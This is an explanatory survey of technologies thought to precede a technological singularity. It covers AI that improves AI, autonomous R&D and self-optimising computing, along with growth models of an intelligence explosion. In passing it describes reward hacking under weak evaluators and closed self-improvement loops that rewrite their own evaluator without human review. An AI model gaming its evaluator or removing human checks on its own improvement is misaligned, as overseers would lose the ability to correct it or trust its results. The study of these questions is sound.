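# Technologies Expected Just Before a Technological Singularity: AI That Improves AI, Autonomous R&amp;D and Self-Optimising Computing

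## What counts as a near-singularity technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or direct. Most versions of the idea rest on an older one, the intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine capability in which machines design better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build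 one before the twentieth century ended.

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined the two ideas. Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, reserved the term for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, because at that point the models people use to predict the future stop working. He expected the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

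The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its widest readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He meant a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Extrapolating from decades of exponential improvement in computing, he predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His argument relies mainly on a steady exponential trend continuing for long enough, and much less on the feedback in Good's argument.

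There is no agreed list of the technologies that should appear just before a technological singularity. Vinge described four routes to it: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also named "symptoms", such as the automation of increasingly high-level jobs. Kurzweil wrote of overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and included strong AI under robotics. The lists differ because Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed about the route.

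It is safer to include only the technologies that Good's argument requires. Machines have to improve the methods by which people build machines, the research behind those methods has to run without waiting for people, and the hardware has to keep up. Vinge recognised the hardware condition when he described a future with no singularity, in which hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work. These conditions give three technologies: AI that improves AI, autonomous research and development (R&D), and computing that optimises itself. They exclude brain interfaces and genetic enhancement, which could produce superhuman intelligence without any AI doing research. Someone who expects superhuman intelligence to arrive by the biological route would choose differently.

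### How an AI system comes to exist

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Training sets these weights. A program gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights so that the next outputs score a little better. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model.

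A model called once on its own only returns an output. To make it act, engineers put it inside a harness, the surrounding code that provides instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps and reacts to what happens along the way. These definitions follow *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers.

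Most of the disputes depend on the remaining term, "evaluator", which means whatever decides whether one version is better than another. It may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues point out that the notion of self-improvement depends on the evaluator, since "better" means better according to some evaluator. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest, and find that stronger evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. When the evaluator is weak, a system can raise its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

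Developers build AI systems in a cycle. They secure compute, choose an architecture (the form of the function) and a learning algorithm, collect and select data, run the training, test the result, wrap it in a harness and release it, then use what they learned to build the next system. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* tests whether models can do the research that builds the next model. It covers architecture, algorithms, and data collection and selection, which implies that recursive self-improvement takes many skills.

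### Where the three technologies enter the cycle

In AI that improves AI, a model proposes a change to part of an AI system, an evaluator scores the changed version, and a program keeps the change if the score went up. The loop then repeats. It is easiest to run on the harness, which consists of text and code that an agent can read and edit, even when the harness is its own. Changing the training data or the learning algorithm takes more compute, because each trial needs a training run. The AI has to write working code and learn from failed attempts, but it needs little sense of which problems matter, because a person has already picked the target and the score.

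An autonomous R&D pipeline covers a longer stretch of the research process, from an idea to a checked result with no human work in between, so it demands much more of the AI. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The missing skill is research judgment, which means picking problems, telling which results to trust, and knowing when to give up.

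Better evaluators would close only part of that gap. Chen and colleagues observe that setting a research direction involves deciding what deserves checking, and then checking whether the result is good. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but can't determine whether it was worth proving.

Self-optimising computing is hardware and software that measure their own performance and change themselves to improve it. It improves the compute on which every other step runs. The targets include the low-level code that runs on a chip, the scheduling of jobs across a data centre, and the design of the chips. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an overview on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had been applied to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. In AlphaEvolve, a Gemini model generates candidate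 algorithms and an automatic evaluator selects among them.

Of the three technologies, self-optimising computing depends least on recent AI. Compilers and databases have tuned their own settings for decades by searching through options that a programmer defined in advance. A capable model can also propose options that the programmer did not include. Much of the work is easy to evaluate by measuring speed and testing that the output is still correct. However, a faster chip or a more efficient schedule only makes research cheaper, and a person or another system still has to decide how to use the extra compute.

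### Three claims that often merge

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then creates a better one still, and so on. Improvement is recursive when it also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. People tend to confuse this with two weaker claims.

The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research. Hardly anyone now disputes it, and Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merges to Claude. But compilers and search engines also helped with AI research, and nobody expected them to cause an intelligence explosion.

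A stronger claim is that each gain in AI capability speeds up the next, because better AI helps more with the research. Evidence for this has to compare successive systems on the same research work. A high share of machine-written code in a single year does not provide that comparison. The claim could also be true even if people remain indispensable. Anthropic describes a future in which AI development is substantially automated and efficiency gains compound, while people still set directions and judge results. It thinks the world is probably heading there.

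A singularity requires a process of improvement that runs without people and sustains itself. A process can meet the first condition and fail the second. If each round yields half the gain of the round before, the total never reaches twice the first gain, however many rounds the machine runs. Growth models address whether real research behaves like that. Anthropic states that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The September 2026 survey by Wen and colleagues, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

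### Getting better, and getting better at improving

In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote a program that makes a simulated robot stack three bowls. After each round, the agent could read where its program had failed, and it revised the program. In one run, the first version succeeded on 31 of 45 table layouts that the agent never saw, and the six revisions succeeded on 38, 41, 40, 39, 40 and 43.

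The program improved, and the improvements carried over from round to round. Across three such runs, revising the previous version beat writing a new one by about ten layouts per round, and nearly nine of those came from inheriting the earlier version. Three runs are too few for statistical significance. The agent kept notes, but the model and the procedure for making revisions did not change. The scores are consistent with this, since they jumped and then levelled off with some fluctuation.

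Now suppose that the agent had used the experience to rewrite its own revising procedure, and that on a new task, hanging up a mug, the new procedure got as far in two rounds as the old one did in six. The agent would then have become better at improving. To be fully recursive, the new procedure would also have to be better at rewriting itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns this into three tests: whether the system acts better, whether the new procedure teaches better, and whether the improved procedure improves itself. Each comparison has to hold budgets equal, and the recursion test revises the procedure once with what it has learned and once with that knowledge frozen. Without these controls, a lucky rewrite or a bigger budget would be mistaken for recursion.

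*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) draws the boundary in the same place. It calls whatever turns experience into changes the "updater". A system with a fixed updater only evolves, and recursive self-improvement begins when experience refines the updater too. Because a changed updater may be worse, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates evidence that a system has revised and passed on its improvement process from evidence that the revised process works better.

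In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. The weak kind optimises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong kind improves the capacity to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this classification and finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

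### Placing a system on the path

Chen and colleagues classify methods by what they improve and who checks the improvement. They sort papers into four categories based on what is improved, and another 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

| What improves | What that involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | Revising outputs, adapting weights to a query, or changing the harness while the system is in use | 393 |
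| The model, through training | Updating weights on data or rewards that the system generated | 340 |
| The evaluator | Building or strengthening the judges and tests that define "better" | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

A system's changes can be checked in three ways. A person may review every change ("human in the loop"). An automatic signal may score the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what gets deployed ("human on the loop"). Or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review, which closes the loop.

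Nearly all of the work is in the middle position, with an automatic score and a human auditor. Closed loops are rare in every category. The most consequential combination is a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, because no fixed outside standard remains. Chen and colleagues use this as their main distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator and tends to converge, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the improvement mechanism.

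The map has known distortions. One person classified the work, largely by keyword rules, and work inside frontier labs appears only where the labs publish it. The grid also doesn't cover whether the objective is right, so a system that pursues the wrong goal very efficiently looks the same on it as one that pursues the right goal. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a November roadmap, uses a similar pair of axes but classifies systems by who drives the improvement instead of who checks it. These can differ within one system, since an agent may think of every change and still need a person's approval for each.

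Anthropic's scheme traces how its own staff have worked. They wrote code themselves from 2021 to 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Coding agents that edit whole files followed in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic describes the present stage as autonomous agents, which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", dated "20XX", agents build and train models themselves.

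These stages track how much of the labour people have handed over, but not whether the method of improvement itself improves. An agent that built its successor from start to finish by an unchanging recipe would be at the end of Anthropic's timeline. *Vision in the Era of Agents* would count a system that revises its own updater under close human supervision as recursive, but that system would be well short of the end of Anthropic's timeline. Good's argument requires a system that both does the work itself and improves its method of improvement.

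The five levels come from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 roadmap by Yi Duan, Ying Liu, Zirui Tang and 32 other researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI summarises them in *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1, people design the upgrades and AI carries them out. At Level 2, the AI also finds its own weaknesses and picks the remedies. Over Levels 3 and 4, it takes charge of its further learning and its adaptation once in use. At Level 5, it can rework the process by which it improves.

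The bowl-stacking agent would probably rate Level 2 for its method, since it reads its failures and chooses the repairs, though it repairs a robot's program, not itself. In Chen and colleagues' grid, it belongs with the systems that improve in deployment under a human auditor.

Duan and colleagues sorted 491 papers onto their ladder, placing 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5, the top level. No singularity has followed, even with work already at Level 5. The levels measure who controls the process rather than how much it achieves, and sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. Under the roadmap, people can still set objectives, protect the evaluations, ration resources and veto releases even at Level 5. AI companies' own safety frameworks use different measures. The Rundown AI notes that one of OpenAI's indicators for its highest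 risk category is sustained improvement from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024.

A single label also hides how uneven automation is within one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an openly released model for mathematics and search, rates eleven of the project's own R&D tasks on another five-level scale that measures only autonomy. Deployment engineering and the running and monitoring of experiments are rated Level 4, where AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people set. Seven tasks are rated Level 3. The lowest-rated tasks, designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm, are at Level 2.

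## Models of when AI research on AI would speed itself up

Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Economists who study research argue that progress accelerates only if the supply of research labour grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. AI that does research adds to that labour, but the easier discoveries are made first, so each new one takes more work. Growth models of AI research start from this comparison, but differ on which grows faster and on what else could hold the research back.

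### The basic model

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. Let R be research effort, for now the number of researchers. Growth economists have long used an equation of this form, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

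The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate a given team can achieve.

While people do the research, a rise in S does not change R, so steady progress needs a workforce that keeps growing. The growth rate of S stays constant only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in S^(−β), which happens when S grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

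Now hand all of the research to AI, on hardware that doesn't grow. The number of artificial researchers is proportional to S, so S takes the place of R:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, then λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. If r equals 1, growth is exponential.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 0.87, 0.76 and 0.66 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 7.7 years. S grows without bound within that time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes six and a half times as long as the first.

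These values keep the arithmetic simple, but real researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is probably below 1, and r can exceed 1 only if β is smaller than λ. If both exponents are smaller but r is the same, doubling times shorten more gradually.

No real technology could follow the accelerating curve until it became infinite. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that efficiency has a ceiling, since no software will ever get the performance of a top expert out of a basic calculator. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this kind of growth hyperbolic and note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually bend it into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows where the bend lies for AI research,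 and the practical question is how many doublings would come before it.

### Estimating r from past progress

Ideas do get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has required ever more research effort. This establishes that β is positive but not that r is below 1, because the products of those industries didn't do the research themselves.

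Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, estimating it requires two measurements. The first is algorithmic progress, the gain in AI capability from better methods with computing power held fixed. Researchers usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and their estimates differ widely. For pretraining, the long first phase of training, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year, and of 1.5-fold at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. For all methods together, they list 3.5-fold and tenfold. Anson Ho and colleagues compared models across many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (November 2025) and estimated about sixfold, according to Genewein and colleagues.

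Research effort is harder to define because it includes staff, the compute for experiments, and the compute that runs AI assistants. Staff numbers at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If effort has roughly tripled each year, the published rates of algorithmic progress give very different values of r.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
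|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 |

The spread comes partly from poor data. Outsiders have to guess how much compute recent models used, and if they guess too high, they credit the compute with gains that came from better methods. Cunningham and colleagues consider the compute estimates uncertain for all models since 2024.

Even with perfect records, a second difficulty would remain. Compute and research effort grew together, so some gains that look algorithmic may have depended on bigger hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which yields large gains at high training compute but small ones at low compute. The gap between the small-scale and frontier estimates fits this explanation. In an explosion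 driven by software alone, hardware would not grow, so gains of this type would run out.

The most detailed attempt to correct for such problems is a paper by Davidson and Houlden from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In an earlier Forethought paper from 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all of the research. Davidson and Houlden start from what they consider the best data, an analysis of computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. They then make five adjustments to that figure.

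| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch AI's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable models | Cheaper training also allows a better model, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods | Fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses have improved as well | 4 |
| No growth in experiments | Compute for experiments would stop rising | 3 |
| No growth in hardware scale | Researchers could no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale | 1.7 |
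| Worsening returns | Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are each large enough to move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that step, the final estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden give a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%.

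Existing estimates of r are based on the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an artificial workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats the relation between the two as unknown. It adds that economists have tested these equations on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, far more slowly than the growth considered here.

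### How much an r of 1.2 would do

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once a company has AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but they expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, with a range of 2 to 32, because duplicated work and a fixed supply of compute for experiments limit the gain. They assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limit, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit.

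The ceiling begins to slow progress well before it is reached. If r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings. At the median settings, progress therefore accelerates for about eight doublings, during which the pace rises by roughly a further sixth. Nearly all of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump in labour, and very little comes from feedback. Feedback becomes the main source of speed in the upper part of the range, where r starts at 2 or 3.

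Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They define a year of progress as the combined gains from better software and growing compute in a recent year, and attribute half of those gains to software. They stress that the inputs involve guesswork, especially the distance to the ceiling, which they estimate partly by comparing AI training with the lifetime learning of a human brain. They also warn that earlier, weaker systems would already have found many of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for the fully automated stage. A version of the simulation that phases automation in gradually gave similar overall results.

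### The compute objection

Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether the method is better. AI could multiply the number of researchers proposing such methods, but on fixed hardware it could not multiply the number of experiments in the same way. A million artificial researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. If so, the first step of the basic model is wrong, because R would stop rising in proportion to S.

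How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two start equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
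| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and adding researchers alone can raise research effort only up to a cap. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the growth equation to derive the conditions for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the familiar condition. At exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, which makes the condition harder to meet. Below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Human researchers would then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

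They then tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, well within the range that permits an explosion.

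Their alternative counts experiments near the scale of the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. The same spending pattern now implies that companies could not substitute labour for experiments, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

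The data are too limited to choose between the two. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Research compute is smaller than training compute in the press report and larger in this estimate, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

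Defenders of a software explosion have several replies. More labour can go into choosing and designing experiments, so that each one yields more. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. If AI became better than people at extrapolating, the same chips would support more useful experiments. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's versions includes this possibility. Davidson and Houlden add that frontier models have grown along with the stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run has not risen, but software has kept improving. Many post-training improvements also need much smaller experiments.

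The *AI 2027* scenario asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of their compute, and they answered about 40%. Davidson and Houlden report that *AI 2027* used this answer to calculate that the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up software progress 21-fold. The answer suggests that researchers can work around a shortage of compute. However, it concerns a tenfold change in the balance between labour and compute, and the calculation extrapolates to a change ninety times as large, where complementarity would show up most strongly.

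Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which slows research down but never caps it. Their results therefore depend on the compute objection being only partly right. They expect a software explosion to last for several factors of ten in algorithmic progress, while Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics they cite, doubt that it would last for more than one.

### Amdahl's law and the work left to people

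So far AI has done all of the research. While it does only part, the rest of the work sets a limit of its own. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point about computer programs in the 1960s. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share p of it becomes k times faster. The accelerated part now takes p/k and the remainder still takes 1 − p, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If 80% of the work becomes 8 times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of the original time, so it is 3.3 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the job would be only five times faster.

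The share p refers to time, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for it. Anthropic credits Claude with 80% of its merged code, but that does not mean Claude does 80% of its research. A researcher might spend 30% of the week writing code and the rest planning, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If AI makes 80% of the coding 8 times faster, p is only 0.24, and the week's work gets done 1.27 times as fast. Coding agents may also produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises AI's share of the code without saving any time.

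Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. In practice, researchers can partly make up for the scarce steps by doing more of the work that has become easier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this effect in a growth model where research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do. Human researchers move to the remaining tasks, and abundant automated work partly compensates for scarce human work. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, automating 80% of them would allow up to about 62 times the original research output if AI labour were unlimited. With an elasticity of zero, the limit would be five times the original output, as in Amdahl's law.

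Either way there is a ceiling, and it rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency gains, which supply more automated labour for tasks AI can already do, from capability gains, which extend the set of tasks. Efficiency gains alone are limited by the ceiling, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires the returns to both to exceed 1. AI doesn't have to take over every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

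Tadepalli estimates returns to efficiency from published rates of algorithmic progress. The estimate of returns to capability relies mainly on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that this time horizon has doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. That trend, combined with an assumption about how many longer tasks remain, gives returns to capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate for returns to efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

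Both central estimates exceed the threshold, and 49% of the simulations produce an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two factors in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress vary widely, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that one number.

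That number also doesn't account for the compute objection. Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for training or experiments can't slow anything down in the model. The capability estimate extrapolates from tasks with a known completion time, and it's unclear how well those represent research judgment, where an evaluator may need months to tell a good choice from a bad one.

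### A threshold for present-day models

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues multiply three responses in the feedback loop: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, after allowing for harder ideas; how much research effort rises with better AI; and how much AI capability rises with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and compute don't grow. This method avoids having to specify how people, AI and compute combine. The first factor is r. The other two are an attempt to measure the relationship between R and S, which the basic model assumed to be proportional.

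They calibrate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The gains that AI engineers report suggest a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, 15% would multiply research productivity by four and 9% by 2.4. By this measure, current feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though the gain per point appears to have been rising.

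In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Some of the necessary figures aren't public. For instance, no lab has disclosed how much of its research budget it spends on running AI models that do research. Self-reported productivity is also an uncertain guide to how fast algorithms improve, because of Amdahl's law.

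Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", when AI is good at improving one part of the system but poor at improving another. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one stage but can't improve the other, total compute falls by almost half and then the spurt ends. Some components also have little room to improve. Chip code that runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can at most double in speed. Spurts are most likely where checking results takes few resources, as with reducing the cost of running a model. Testing a new architecture takes far more, so AI may speed up that part of the research last.

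Acceleration could also be limited to algorithms. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, but that AI may not be as good at medicine, law or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not, for example if those abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. This would satisfy the equation for an explosion but would not be a technological singularity.

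### Losses and delays in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is lossy, since part of each gain disappears before it can help produce the next. Losses could arise, for example, when a promising change fails its evaluation, works only on small models, or waits for human review. According to METR, Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which is a much higher bar than AI helping with AI research.

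A model published in September 2026 gives such losses a place in the mathematics. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for the number of new infections that each infection causes. For AI research, it is the number of further units of improvement that one unit leads to:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

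The potential gain is the increase in research productivity that better AI would bring if nothing got in the way. The surviving share is the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, training and deployment into the next system. The model multiplies the two and divides by the hardening rate. If the result is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. In one of Burtsev's examples, the potential gain is 3, half of it survives, and the hardening rate is 2, so the result starts at 0.75. As AI improves, more of the gain survives, and the result rises slightly above 1 before increasing difficulty lowers it again.

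Whether Lambert's objection holds then depends on the size of the losses. They slow the process, but they prevent self-amplification only if they keep the reproduction number below 1. A system that loses half of every gain can still amplify itself if the potential gain is more than twice the hardening rate. Autonomy alone does not determine the share of gains that survives, because a fully automated lab may lose most of its gains to faulty results, while one with many human reviewers may pass most of them on.

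The speed of progress doesn't show which side of the threshold a lab is on. In Burtsev's model, extra money, staff or chips speed up the growth and the hardening together, so they raise the pace without changing the reproduction number. Progress just above the threshold would at first look ordinary. To tell which side a lab is on, one would have to measure over several generations whether each gain in research ability makes the next gain larger.

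The time it takes to build each new AI system separately limits how fast improvements can compound. However quickly the research goes, an improvement can't compound until it is built into a working successor. If that takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.5, the effect of a small improvement takes at least ten months to double. A lab can raise this limit only by shortening the cycle or increasing the reproduction number.

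Burtsev also simulates the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across many tasks, to superintelligence. Without feedback, the simulation takes 24 years to reach AGI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback that never passes the threshold shortens the second stage to 53 years, and the strongest feedback shortens it to less than six months. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the feedback strengths, so Burtsev chose values that produce different patterns, and he took the 24 years from expert surveys. Feedback shortens the second stage far more than the first, so two people who agree on when AGI will arrive could still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will follow.

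The equation also applies to groups of labs. For example, three labs might each turn one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of their own next improvement and gain another 0.2 from each of the other two. Each lab alone would be below the threshold, but together they would reach 1.1. Published papers, shared software and staff who change employers carry improvements between labs. An estimate for a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the field.

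### Loops through chips and money

All of these results hold hardware constant or take its growth as given. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots expand chip production. The software loop is the quickest because a lab can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns. A new chip design has to be manufactured, and higher output has to wait for new factories to be built.

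The slower loops weaken the compute objection, because a software explosion that stalls for lack of experiments could resume when more chips arrive. They also involve the wider economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how abundant machine intelligence used across the economy could boost other technologies and the production of goods. Cunningham and colleagues extend their own condition to include an economic loop, in which better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for chips and data, and these make the next AI better. This loop is already operating at the level of a single company.

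The strengths of the loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, training compute and data bought with AI revenue add 0.3, and extra research compute adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single loop would be enough. Evidence that the software loop is too weak on its own therefore can't rule out an acceleration. It suggests a slower one, limited by the pace of investment and construction, so people would have more time to notice it.

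Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, is already growing fast without any new feedback. Genewein and colleagues estimate growth of about ten times a year by multiplying three yearly trends: 1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more spending, and 3 times better algorithms. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for very long, so keeping up the pace would eventually require faster gains in computing per dollar or algorithms, the two factors that AI research could affect.

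Effective compute is an input, and Genewein and colleagues describe two ways it could translate into ability. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, exponential growth in compute gives exponential growth in ability. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, the same growth gives only linear improvement. In the second case, even an explosion in software efficiency could look from outside like several years of good progress.

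## Experiments in which AI agents rewrite AI agents

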